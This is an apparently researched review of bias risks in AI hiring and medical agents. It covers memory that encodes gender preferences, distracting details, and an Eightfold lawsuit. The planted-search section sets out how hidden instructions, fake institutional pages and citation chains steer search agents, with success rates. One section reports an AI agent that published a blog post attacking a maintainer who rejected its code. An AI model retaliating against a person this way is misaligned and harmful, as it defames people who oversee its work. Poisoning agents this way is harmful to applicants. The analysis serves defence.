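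*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025) found the opposite relationship when it had models act as people of different genders, races and political views in simulated situations. The more advanced models showed less bias when asked directly, but their choices differed more between groups. An employer therefore cannot infer how biased an agent's decisions will be from its answers to questions about stereotypes. None of these experiments had an agent run an ordinary web search and then score matched applicants. That would be easy to test by adding a typical article about the occupation to half of the runs and comparing how much the decisions shift for men and for women.

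### How past choices become a note about preferences

A stored note can return in every later task, while search results may disappear from the context when a task ends. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes retrieval bias, which comes from the documents a search returns, from memory bias, which comes from an inference the agent saved. For example, an agent might guess that someone has a low income, save the guess, and treat it as fact in later tasks. Because the guess appears in no official record, a request to correct the record will not change it.

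Notes can also gain authority when the agent saves them. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026), which studies how attackers plant such notes through social media posts, reports that some personal agents keep their memory in a file and load it as part of the system prompt. As described earlier, models learn to give system text the highest priority and tool results the lowest. A saved remark from a web page can therefore have the same priority in a later session as an operator's instruction.

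In hiring, the most obvious thing to remember is whom a recruiter chose before. Gharat, Agrawal and Patro (2026), in *From Personalization to Prejudice*, built an agent that does this and measured what happened to men and women. They used a public collection of short professional biographies, 10,000 invented job postings and 1,000 simulated recruiters. The full process had five steps:

1. For each posting, the researchers drew 4 to 10 biographies from the same profession and recorded one as the recruiter's choice.
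2. Language models turned the recruiter's choices into a written summary of preferences.
3. When the recruiter asked for candidates, a small model rewrote the request in light of the history, and GPT-4.1 expanded it into a job description.
4. A search program compared that description with every biography in the pool and returned the 20 most similar.
5. GPT-4.1 put the 20 in a new order, using the job description and the summary of preferences.

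The agent often mentioned gender in its notes before it had looked at any new candidate. About 73% of the summaries favoured or disfavoured one gender, by GPT-4.1's own classification, while 26% stated that gender made no difference. Of the rewritten requests, 60.5% mentioned a gender preference.

A record of choices is poor evidence of such a preference. A recruiter who ignores gender and picks ten people from evenly mixed pools will still choose seven or more of the same gender about a third of the time. If the pool for a profession is 85% male, most of the recruiter's choices will be men even if the recruiter has no preference. If a summary describes either pattern as a preference, the next search will include an instruction based only on chance or the make-up of the profession.

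### Where the gap between men and women appears

Since recruiters look mostly at the top of a list, Gharat and colleagues gave each place a share of attention:

*attention at place r = [1 ÷ log₂(r + 1)] ÷ [the sum of 1 ÷ log₂(r + 1) over all 20 places]*

The first place gets 14% of the attention and the twentieth gets 3%. Men's share is the total attention given to the places men hold, and women have the rest. The table shows men's share after the search and after the re-ranking, for recruiters whose recorded choices were men and for those whose recorded choices were women.

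| What the agent did | Search, male history | Search, female history | Re-ranking, male history | Re-ranking, female history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search without memory, re-rank with it | 83% | 61% | 84% | 51% |
| Ten men and ten women, re-rank with memory | 53% | 52% | 58% | 40% |
| Memory in both steps, gender kept out of the query | 61% | 37% | 68% | 30% |
| Memory in both steps, gender available for the query | 61% | 26% | 69% | 21% |
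| Memory in both steps, gender words removed | 55% | 39% | 56% | 40% |

The search in the top row used no memory, yet men's share was already 22 points higher for recruiters with male histories. This is because the researchers built the histories by basing the chance of choosing a man on the proportion of men in the profession, so male histories belong mostly to professions where searches find mostly men anyway. The search method may also add some bias. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, simulated screening with this kind of similarity search and found significant discrimination in some systems, especially against Black men.

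The effect of memory is therefore the change in the difference between the two kinds of recruiter. When the agent searched with memory but kept gender out of the query, the difference was 24 points, hardly more than the 22 without memory. When gender was available for the query, the difference was 35 points, and re-ranking then widened it to 48. In the balanced test, which started with ten men and ten women, re-ranking raised the difference from 1 point to 18. Memory seems to have widened the difference at two stages, when the model wrote gender into the query and when it reordered the results.

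Even the balanced test leaves some doubt, because the researchers did not run the re-ranking without memory. GPT-4.1 might have moved women up for nursing and men up for surgery without any history. To rule that out, researchers could give the agent the same job and the same 20 candidates twice, once with a history of choosing men and once with a history of choosing women.

Gharat and colleagues also tested whether the new order reflected merit. For each candidate, they counted the people of the other gender who ranked higher despite a less relevant biography. Re-ranking increased the total in 77% of cases, and in 57% after they removed gender words. But they measured relevance by how closely a biography resembled the name of the profession, and almost any re-ranking on other grounds would disturb that order. Their evidence that memory is useful has a similar weakness. The personalised lists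 resembled the recruiter's earlier choices more closely than the ordinary lists did (average similarity 0.52 against 0.41), but an agent can score well on this measure by repeating past choices, including any that were unfair.

### Remarks that build up over time

Memory can also pick up stereotypes from conversations unrelated to hiring. In *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a user who asked an agent 100 exam-style questions. In some runs, up to 30% of the questions included a prejudiced remark, such as a complaint that blamed a setback on a group of people. The agent saved every exchange. After every 20 questions, the researchers gave it scoring tasks, such as predicting salaries, for people who were identical except for one trait, such as race or age.

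The bias measure is the standard deviation of the groups' average scores, on a scale from 0 to 100. For two groups, it equals half the gap between them. With one memory system, Mem0, DeepSeek-V3.1's figure rose by 5.65 after 80 questions, which for two groups would widen the gap by about 11 points. With two other memory systems, it rose by about 2. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash stayed nearly flat, so agents with memory do not always drift this way. When the remarks concerned one trait and the test concerned another, the measured bias still rose in 70% of the combinations.

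A stored profile of the user can also affect a model's judgments about other people. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) gave models a description of the user before standard tests about how other people would feel in various situations. The models answered more accurately when the description was of someone from a privileged background, although the situations had nothing to do with the user.

An agent can acquire a prejudice that no one has expressed to it. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), models assigned members of invented groups to tasks. The groups did not differ, but the models came to sort them into separate tasks, more unequally than human participants did. Newer and larger models produced more unequal assignments. The researchers connect this to the trade-off between trying new options and repeating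 what has worked. For example, if an agent's first successful hire comes from group A and it keeps choosing from group A for that reason, it never learns that people from group B would have done equally well.

A hiring agent could enter such a cycle if it recommends candidates, the recruiter chooses from its list, and the choice is stored in its memory. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that people tend to follow biased recommendations between equally qualified candidates, which would help to keep the cycle going. Suppose recent choices were 60% men, and each new list increases the departure from an even split by a fifth. If the recruiter chooses in proportion to the list and the new choices replace the old ones, the share of men will reach 75% after five rounds. If each list instead reduces the departure by a fifth, the share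 will fall to 53%. Gharat and colleagues ran only one round, so their results do not show which of these would happen.

### Proposed corrections

*Memories That Discriminate*, the 2026 follow-up to the hiring experiment, proposes two methods for adding fairness instructions while the agent is working, Fairness Regulation Learning and Task-Aware In-Context Fairness Regulation Learning. The timing makes sense because the gap arises at identifiable steps, so an instruction could arrive just as the agent writes the query or reorders the list. Fixed instructions have a weaker record. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, a fixed instruction to ignore biased history reduced DeepSeek's drift by only 4% with one memory system, and it sometimes made the model overcompensate in favour of marginalised groups. The anti-bias instructions in the careers-page experiment were also unreliable.

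Ma and colleagues had more success with labels. A second model, with no memory of its own, inspected each retrieved note and attached a warning that named the type and direction of any bias. When DeepSeek-V3.1 inspected notes for an agent running on the same model, the agent's drift fell by 43% to 55%, depending on the memory system. With the small Llama 3.2 3B as the inspector, drift fell by a fifth with one memory system and rose slightly with the other two. A company that chose a small inspector to save money might therefore get no protection.

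Removing gender words from the recruiter's history and the candidates' biographies had the clearest effect in the hiring experiment. Re-ranking no longer widened the difference between recruiters with male and female histories, which stayed at 16 points. That is less than the 22 points without any memory, so much of the remaining difference may reflect the professions rather than the notes. But the researchers still found words in the cleaned text, such as "actress" and "husband", from which an agent could infer gender. Storing the recruiter's stated reasons for a choice, instead of the agent's guess about them, could also keep gender out of the notes from the start, though those reasons can be biased too.

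## Web pages about a named person

When an agent searches for an applicant's name, it finds pages about that person or about someone else with the same name. Some are good evidence, such as a register entry showing that a nursing licence has lapsed. Others are false, outdated or hostile, and the applicant may never learn that the agent read them.

### An attack written by an AI agent

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib, rejected a small code change from an account called crabby-rathbun. The account belonged to MJ Rathbun, an AI agent running on OpenClaw, a program that lets agents work with little supervision. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) reports that the agent replied with a link to a blog post accusing Shambaugh by name of gatekeeping and prejudice. The agent later posted an apology, but kept submitting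 code to other projects and blogging about doing so.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his own site, Shambaugh explains that matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions. He had also set this task aside for beginners and spent longer describing it than he would have needed to fix it himself. The maintainers later decided the speed-up was too fragile to merge anyway.

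The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. The Decoder reports that the operator called the project a social experiment, denied ordering the post or reading it before publication, and apologised. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might do this by itself, but pointed out that a person could easily prompt one to do it.

PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* quotes Shambaugh asking whether ChatGPT, reviewing his next job application for an employer, would find the post and report that he was a prejudiced hypocrite. He told WTOP, in *Are you ready for AI to defame you online?* (2026), that the post was on the first page of Google's results for his name a day after the incident. He presented the harm to his job prospects as hypothetical, and did not say that any employer had checked him this way or turned him down.

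The post was hostile to Shambaugh, but its apparent purpose was to shame him into accepting the code, not to sway a screening agent, so it was not adversarial text in the sense used so far. A filter that looks for instructions addressed to a model would probably let it through.

### From the post to a hiring decision

The post could keep Shambaugh from getting a job only if an agent searched for his name, opened the page, connected it with the right person, gave the accusation weight, and lowered its assessment enough to change the outcome. The parties to a lawsuit discussed below dispute whether commercial screening tools look up applicants online.

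What an agent learns about a person also depends on which pages it can open. Shambaugh's site blocks AI agents, and he could not work out how to unblock them, so an agent might have been able to read the attack but not his reply. Within days of the attack, the technology news site Ars Technica published an article that attributed invented quotations to him, apparently without anyone intending to harm him. He guessed that someone had asked an AI tool to collect quotes from his blog, and that the tool made them up when it could not open the page. Ars Technica took the article down and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotes.

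Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to its post rather than to his account or the full discussion. His estimate is informal and describes human readers, not models, but it suggests that an accusation persuades more readers when they see it alone. His case was covered widely enough that a later search would probably find his side too. A less newsworthy victim might get no coverage, and the attack could be the most detailed page about them.

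### Planted claims in search results

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested whether agents pass on false claims planted on the web. They wrote 44 questions asking for product or service recommendations in health, finance, law and consumer technology. Each of 13 models answered every question once with genuine search results and six times with different kinds of planted text, for a total of 308 cases per model, including 264 attacks. An attack succeeded if the final answer recommended whatever the attacker was promoting.

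The planted material replaced either the first result or the first three results in a list of up to ten. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, on average and for three of the models.

| Planted material | 13-model average | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order hidden in the page's code | 0.3 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| False information hidden in the page's code | 2.4 | 18.2 | 0 | 0 |
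| False search summary above a neutral page | 1.2 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| One page posing as an institution | 14.2 | 27.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Three pages that seem to agree independently | 24.8 | 72.7 | 2.3 | 0 |
| An "institution", a review citing it, and a forum post citing both | 37.2 | 65.9 | 2.3 | 0 |
| All attacks | 13.4 | 31.4 | 0.8 | 0 |

Each percentage for one model and one kind of attack is based on 44 cases, so 2.3% is a single success. The differences between models are still far too large to be due to chance.

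Visible false evidence worked much better than hidden instructions. Chen and colleagues suggest that safety training teaches models to recognise and refuse instructions, but when a planted page only supplies evidence, the model draws the attacker's conclusion itself. On Gemini 3 Flash, hidden text also worked eight times as often when it was phrased as information rather than as an instruction.

The number of different sources also mattered. In a further test on Gemini 3 Flash, attacks using apparently independent pages succeeded in 39% of cases with one planted page, 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating the same page made almost no difference, and neither did moving the planted pages down the list of results. The model seems to have counted sites regardless of whether they had separate grounds for their claims. One accusation against a person can easily produce several pages, such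 as a blog post, a news summary and a forum thread, all based on the same account. A rule that requires a second source would have to consider whether the sources share an origin.

An official appearance helped some attacks. The pages posing as institutions had plausible addresses, invented credentials and academic formatting. The researchers did not test the same words on a plain page, so the 14% average does not isolate the effect of looking official. The software around the model also affected the success rate of these pages. When Gemini 3 Flash ran inside OpenClaw with nearly default settings, the rate rose from 27% to 59%. With two other models, it fell by 9 and 11 points.

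The models overrated the credibility of their own answers. On consumer technology questions where an attack had succeeded, they rated it at 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a separate auditing model rated the same answers at 0.30. A recruiter who asks the agent how reliable its assessment is may therefore get false reassurance.

### How far the results apply to people

Some differences between recommending a product and assessing an applicant suggest that the figures above are too low for people. One is that a model usually knows less about an applicant than about a product. GPT-5.4-mini accepted only 2 of the 264 planted claims in the main experiment. Chen and colleagues then asked it to recommend "skills", add-ons for AI agents, after planting three pages that praised a skill they had invented. It accepted the invented skill in all ten cases and gave the exact command to install it. In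 a follow-up with three kinds of agent software, it accepted 17 of 18 invented skills, and the larger GPT-5.5 accepted 16.

The researchers suspect that GPT models, which searched little, relied on what they had learned in training. That would protect a model on questions about well-known brands, but not on questions about subjects new to it. Most job applicants are as unfamiliar to a model as an invented skill, so GPT-5.4-mini's near-perfect resistance in the main experiment is weak evidence that it would resist a false page about a nurse.

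Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted none of the planted claims, but even with genuine search results, it gave no useful answer to any of the ten questions about OpenClaw skills. In eight answers, it denied that OpenClaw or a skill for it existed. It did not do this with another agent program or with ordinary developer tools. A screening agent this suspicious of an obscure employer or a small professional award could reject an honest applicant because it could not confirm their history.

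It may also be easier to get an agent to retrieve a page when the target is a person. Chen and colleagues guaranteed that each agent's first search returned the planted material. An attacker could do that for a popular product only by outranking many established sites. Far fewer pages compete for an uncommon personal name, as the quick rise of the post about Shambaugh suggests.

The planted pages in the experiment promoted something, while an attack on an applicant aims at rejection. Rejecting one applicant among hundreds does little harm to the selection, so an accusation that only partly sways an agent could still get the applicant rejected. Some of the failed attacks had a partial effect. Of those that used the chain of citations, 15% moved the answer at least 0.3 of the way from the correct answer (0) to the attacker's aim (1). For failed attacks using hidden orders, the figure was 2.5%.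 Because hidden orders almost never succeeded, this is a rough estimate of how often answers move that far by chance. A partial shift may not change a recommendation, but it could make an applicant miss a cut-off, for example by lowering their score from 7 to 6.

Other differences could instead weaken the effect. A screening agent can compare the web page with the applicant's own file, and a detailed job description makes a quarrel over a code change less relevant. The largest developers have also released newer models since the experiment. To measure the net effect, researchers could give an agent matched applications and have its search return either a hostile page about the applicant or a neutral page of the same length. The applicants' names would have to be unknown to the model, because results for famous people would not apply to other applicants.

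### Namesakes, old records and irrelevant facts

An agent can mistake one person for another even when nobody has written a page to mislead it. Suppose 200 people in a country share an applicant's name, and a newspaper reports that one of them has been convicted of fraud. Based on the name alone, the chance that the applicant is the convicted person is 1 in 200. If the article also gives the convicted person's town, and the applicant is one of five people with that name who live there, the chance rises to 1 in 5. An agent that treated a match on name and town as proof would still be wrong about four of those five people.

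People with common names face this risk more often. Suppose each namesake has a 1% chance of being the subject of a damaging page. For an applicant with *n* namesakes, the chance that at least one such page exists is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 5% with five namesakes and 63% with 100. The 1% figure is invented, but the same effect could create a gap between groups even if the model has no prejudice and the agent treats every page the same way. If one ethnic group has less varied names than another, its members will have more namesakes and suffer more wrong matches.

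A page about the right person can also be out of date. A report of an arrest may stay online after a court acquits the person, and a notice of a suspended nursing licence may outlast the suspension. The attack on Shambaugh went out of date in a smaller way. It demanded that he judge the code on its merits, and an agent that opened only the original post would not learn that the maintainers later did so and decided against the code.

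Some facts about an applicant are true and current but irrelevant to the job. Employers could get such facts long before web search. In 1969 Senator William Proxmire told the US Senate about a company with files on 45 million people. The files covered their drinking, marital quarrels and adultery, and came largely from conversations with neighbours. A search for an applicant's name can now return similar material from forums, local news and old social media posts. It can also reveal a protected trait that the résumé left out, such as a religion or a disability.

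An employer's agent should discard a namesake's record entirely, check whether an old record is still accurate, and ignore an irrelevant fact even if it is well confirmed. Better evidence of identity would help the agent rule out namesakes but not recognize irrelevant facts.

### The right to see and dispute a report

Proxmire was introducing the bill that became the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. The Act covers more than credit. The complaint in *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc.*, which two job applicants filed in a California court in January 2026, sets out the relevant rules. A "consumer report" includes information about someone's character, general reputation, personal characteristics or way of life, if a consumer reporting agency supplies it to help decide whether the person gets a job. A consumer reporting agency is a business that regularly assembles or evaluates such information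 to provide reports to others.

Where the Act applies, an applicant has rights at several stages:

1. Before obtaining a report, the employer must tell the applicant in a separate document and get permission.
2. The agency must follow reasonable procedures to make the report as accurate as possible, and must generally leave out unfavourable items more than seven years old, except criminal convictions.
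3. Before rejecting the applicant because of the report, the employer must give notice and a copy, so that the applicant has a chance to correct it.
4. The agency must show people their information and its sources on request, and must investigate anything they dispute as inaccurate or incomplete.

These rules address only some of the problems above. An applicant who saw a report containing a namesake's fraud conviction could have the conviction removed. The seven-year limit excludes some old records, and someone in Shambaugh's position could argue that an accusation without his reply is incomplete. But the right to dispute errors is little help against a fact that is true and recent but irrelevant, because such a fact is neither inaccurate nor incomplete. Correcting the agency's report also leaves the web page unchanged, so the next employer's agent may still find it.

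### The applicants' suit against Eightfold

Eightfold sells hiring software to companies including Microsoft and PayPal. Its Match Score rates how well an applicant fits a job from 0 to 5, in half-point steps, and employers can sort applicants by it. Erin Kistler, one of the two applicants, has a degree in computer science and about 19 years' experience in product and project management. In December 2025 she applied for two senior product manager jobs at PayPal, through web addresses that included Eightfold's name, and got no interview. She says she received no separate notice that a report would be obtained and no copy of any report.

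The complaint argues that the score and the profile behind it are a consumer report, and that Eightfold is therefore a consumer reporting agency. It cites Eightfold's privacy policy as confirming that the company takes professional data from LinkedIn, Stack Overflow and GitHub, and also cites marketing material about data on more than a billion people. It alleges that Eightfold collects applicants' social media profiles, location data and device activity as well. It makes that allegation about Kistler herself "upon information and belief", the usual legal phrase for something a party expects to prove but does not know first-hand.

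National Law Review's *AI Hiring Under Fire* (2026) points out that the suit does not claim the software is biased. Kistler's complaint is that nobody let her see her file, so she does not identify any wrong entries in it.

Eightfold denies that it gathers information in this way, saying it does "not scrape social media and the like" (Fisher Phillips, *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations*, 2026). The case moved to federal court in the Northern District of California, where Eightfold asked the judge to dismiss it. The company argued that it makes software which employers build into their own systems to analyse information that applicants provide (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). In its reply brief, it added that it neither compiles files on applicants from outside sources nor sells reports (MLex, *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing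 US privacy case*, 9 July 2026). The court had not ruled when Eightfold filed that brief.

The two sides disagree about facts as well as law. If Eightfold adds information from other websites to an applicant's file, it looks much like the companies Proxmire described. If it only compares a submitted résumé with a job description, there may be no outside record for the applicant to correct. The Act could still apply in that case, because its definition covers businesses that evaluate information as well as those that assemble it. An applicant could also have good reason to challenge a score based entirely on true facts, though it is less clear what correcting a prediction would involve.

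TechTarget's opinion piece *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues that the law regulates whoever produces the reports, not whoever builds the tools used to produce them. A company that sells database software does not become a reporting agency because its customers store personal data in it. The comparison is weaker if, as the complaint alleges, Eightfold keeps applicants' data and uses it to evaluate them and others for different employers, because a database company does not normally use one customer's records to answer another customer's questions.

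Timing would be a problem even if the applicants won. The Act requires the employer to provide a copy of the report before rejecting someone, but software that ranks hundreds of people may never formally reject the person in 300th place. The recruiter stops reading before reaching that name. The complaint addresses this by counting a lower ranking as an unfavourable decision. On that reading, an employer would have to send reports to many applicants before using the ranking, which would be expensive but would let applicants catch a namesake's record in time.

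The TechTarget argument also suggests that a ruling for the applicants might leave a gap in the law. An employer that has its own agent search for each applicant's name is gathering information for itself and supplying no report to anyone else, so the Act may not apply. The agent could read the same blog post that an outside company would have put in a report, and give it the same weight, but the applicant would then have no right under the Act to see it.

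## Irrelevant details in medical and hiring decisions

Unlike a web page that accuses an applicant, some details that an agent reads have no bearing on its decision, such as a patient's joke, a typing error or a weaker candidate's CV. If they shift the decision, they are innocent distractions, like the note about parking in the nurse's file. They are easiest to study in medicine because exam questions have known answers, which lets researchers tell when an added sentence causes a mistake.

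### Stray remarks in medical questions

Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, added a sentence to questions written in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each sentence used a term from a wrong answer, either figuratively or about someone other than the patient. One question described a man who smelled of alcohol and slurred his speech. The researchers added that his aunt's friend carried candy for her low blood sugar. GPT-4o cited the candy and chose low blood sugar as the cause of the man's symptoms.

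Accuracy fell by between 1.3% and 17.9%, depending on the model and the kind of sentence. General open-weight models lost about 11% on average and commercial models about 4%. The reasoning models o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were among the least affected. Excerpts from a standard medical textbook also lowered most models' accuracy, in one case by 10.3%, so text from a good source can distract a model too.

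Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) built a harder version in *EXCISE*. For each question, a model wrote up to 24 sentences of each kind, and the researchers kept the one that most misled a reference model. Two doctoral students checked 100 of the resulting questions and found that the added sentence never changed the correct answer. Nine open-weight models, some of them medical or reasoning models, lost 19 to 32 points. They were 2.4 to 3.6 times as likely as before to choose the wrong answer that the sentence hinted at. Because the researchers picked the most misleading sentences, these losses are closer to a worst case than to what a chance remark would cause.

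Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information made almost no difference in either experiment. An early study, *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023), had found that such an instruction helped on school maths problems. Models may still be influenced by details they recognise as distractions. In one example from Hong and colleagues, a model labelled a remark about an aunt's parrot a red herring in its written reasoning and then used it as a clue.

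### Tone and typing errors in patients' messages

A message's style can also affect the advice a patient gets. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered each of 61 invented cancer cases and 147 posts from a Reddit health forum in nine ways meant to leave the medical facts unchanged. GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a medical model answered each version three times. The smaller Llama model recorded whether each answer, including its own, told the patient to manage at home, to see a clinician, or to get a resource such as a test.

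The table shows the results for managing at home, averaged over the four models. The figures are percentage points above the variation when the models answered the original message again. The last column covers switches to home care that conflicted with clinicians' answers.

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Switched to home care | Switched wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
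| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Patient's gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Patient's gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

All of these increases except the 1.0 for typing errors were statistically significant. Yet overall accuracy on these cases did not change, so other kinds of mistake must have become rarer. A hospital that checked only accuracy would not notice that more patients who needed care were being told to stay at home.

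The alterations harmed women more than men. With extra spaces in the messages, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men. After most of the alterations, the models were also more likely to wrongly tell women that they didn't need to see a clinician. Advice to men about managing at home was sometimes less stable than advice to women, but women were still wrongly advised to stay at home more often. Similar gaps appeared when the researchers removed signs of gender and grouped patients by the gender the model guessed.

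Some of the alterations may have been medically relevant. A patient who sounds unsure about a symptom gives a doctor less information, so a change in advice could be reasonable. Extra spaces and lower case are better tests because they contain no information about the illness. The smaller Llama model both rewrote the tone of the messages and classified the answers, which could have added errors, though the researchers checked samples by hand. Doctors may also react to tone. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compares how clinicians' and models' treatment decisions change when they are given the same altered cases.

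### Names and gender in emergency triage

Emergency departments in the United States commonly sort patients into five levels, from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, had five models assign levels to cases based on records from a Boston hospital. They made 9,346 pairs of cases with the same complaint, vital signs, history and medication, but changed the patient's gender and invented first name within each pair. They added no other text, so any distraction would come from the line that identified the patient.

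Young and Matthews also ran the pairs with name, age and gender removed. The two versions of a case should then be practically identical, so any remaining differences between their decisions give an estimate of the noise floor, which is how much decisions vary when the file stays the same. The last column of the table uses the original pairs, with those details included. It divides the number of pairs in which the woman got the less urgent level by the number in which the man did.

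| Model | Level differed, gender and name swapped | Level differed, name, age and gender removed | Women less urgent ÷ men less urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

The researchers treat different decisions in more than 5% of pairs as evidence that a model is sensitive to gender. That threshold works for Gemini, which almost always repeated its decision when the identifying details were gone, but not for Nemotron or Mistral. Their decisions differed at least as often without those details, so most of their differences were probably noise.

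DeepSeek's total was no higher than its noise floor either, but noise should affect men and women equally. DeepSeek gave the woman the less urgent level in about 8 of every 100 pairs and gave it to the man in about 4. The imbalance disappeared when the researchers removed the identifying details, which is good evidence that those details had caused it. In further tests, changing only the gender still put women at a disadvantage with DeepSeek. With Gemini, the imbalance appeared only when the first name, which has no clinical relevance, changed too.

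Group averages hid most of this, since the share of patients in the two most urgent levels differed between women and men by at most 2.4 percentage points in any model. Telling the models to ignore demographics hardly improved DeepSeek's stability and made two other models much less stable. With that instruction, GPT-4.1 Nano's decisions differed in 38% of pairs.

Human decisions are not a neutral standard for such tests. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) trained a model to imitate triage decisions recorded in a French hospital and found that the model's decisions differed by gender. The pattern also appeared with data from the Boston hospital. The researchers caution that these findings concern what staff recorded and do not yet establish how staff treated patients.

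### A weaker candidate who changes the choice

In hiring, the irrelevant detail can be another applicant. Suppose a hospital wants a nurse with experience in clinical decision-making and patient care, and values both equally. This example draws on a prompt from *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova and Yordanov, 2024).

| Candidate | Years of clinical decision-making | Years of patient care |
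|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 5 |

C has less experience than A in both areas and should never get the job. A and B are equally good, so a fair recruiter would choose each half the time, whether or not C applies. Suppose a model chooses A in 50% of runs without C, but with C present it chooses A in 62%, B in 36% and C in 2% (these percentages are invented). The decision shift for A is +12 points, although nothing about A or B has changed. Psychologists call this the attraction effect and call C a decoy. A beats C in both areas and B beats C in only one, which can make A look like the safer choice.

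Valkanova and Yordanov tested six jobs and averaged the results over every order of the candidates, because the order also affects the choice. The decoy raised A's chances for all six jobs with GPT-3.5 and for five with GPT-4. A warning that explained the effect and gave an example did not reduce it on average. Both models are now old, and the candidates were described by two numbers, which are much easier to compare than real CVs, so the size of the effect in a current screening system is unknown.

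Decoys can enter an agent's context by accident. A search may return too many candidates, or a database may hold an applicant's old CV next to the new one. An old CV usually shows less experience in every area, so it makes a good decoy in the applicant's favor. An applicant could also create a decoy deliberately by sending a second, weaker application under another name, which would be adversarial text. An agent that scores each applicant in a separate context avoids the problem, because the decoy is never in the context when the agent scores the applicant it would favor.

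### Copying, anchoring and dilution

Contextual entrainment is the best-supported of several explanations for why irrelevant text affects an answer. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that language models raise the probability of any token that has already appeared in the context, even a random one. After the sentence "Japan is in Asia", for example, a Llama model gave "Asia" a higher probability as the continent of Greece. The probability of such a token typically started between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 and could increase 10- to 100-fold, so it often remained small.

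A small bias matters most when the decision is close. Suppose a model gives an applicant a 7 with probability 50%, a 6 with probability 40%, and other scores with probability 10%. If an irrelevant "6" in the file multiplies the weight of that score by 1.65, the probability of a 6 rises to 52% and the probability of a 7 falls to 40%. If the model had instead given a 7 with probability 95% and a 6 with probability 2%, the same bias would raise the probability of a 6 to just over 3%.

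Niu and colleagues traced the effect to between 3% and 10% of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Switching these heads off greatly reduced the effect. But Hong and colleagues found that this kind of remedy also discards useful information. In four models, switching off selected heads raised accuracy from 41% to 59% when the added sentence hinted at a wrong answer. When the sentence hinted at the right answer, switching them off lowered accuracy from 79% to 33%, because the models had started to avoid whatever the sentence mentioned. Blocking attention to the added sentence kept accuracy at 64% to 65% in both cases, close to normal, but this requires knowing which sentence to block, a problem discussed in the section on filtering.

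Entrainment can affect opinions as well as factual answers, according to *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026). Entrainment fits the cases of the candy and the parrot, and the earlier shopping experiment in which criticism of a product made models choose it more often. It does not explain why extra spaces change medical advice, since spaces do not name any answer. It also does not easily explain why a decoy helps A and not B.

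Anchoring is the tendency to move an estimate towards a number one has just seen. If a file mentions parking space 2, anchoring should turn some 7s into 6s, whereas entrainment should produce a few more scores of exactly 2. The evidence for anchoring here is indirect. Shi and colleagues found that irrelevant sentences in maths problems were generally harder to ignore when their numbers were of a plausible size, but a model could make the same errors by copying or using the wrong number. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's accuracy fell when the prompt assertively stated someone else's opinion. This resembles anchoring, but on an opinion, which is at least relevant to the question.

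A further possibility is dilution, in which relevant facts lose influence as they become a smaller part of the input. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of quantity by adding 1 to 15 irrelevant statements to maths problems. On five-step problems, the share that Grok-3-Beta solved with every step correct fell from 43% to 19%, and GPT-4.1's share fell from 26% to 2%. The accuracy of the models' final answers fell less than these figures suggest, because a solution with one faulty step counted as a failure.

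The researchers describe the growth in errors with a power law:

*error rate ∝ m^δ*

Here *m* is the number of irrelevant statements, and a larger *δ* means that errors grow faster. For Grok-3-Beta, the reported *δ* rose from 0.11 on two-step problems to 0.49 on five-step problems. At those values, doubling the number of irrelevant statements would increase errors by about 8% on two-step problems and 40% on five-step problems. The *δ* of 0.49 does not fit the step-by-step results above, in which errors rose from 57% to 81% as the number of irrelevant statements increased fifteenfold, which implies a *δ* of about 0.13. The finding that errors grow with the amount of irrelevant text is therefore more reliable than the reported rate.

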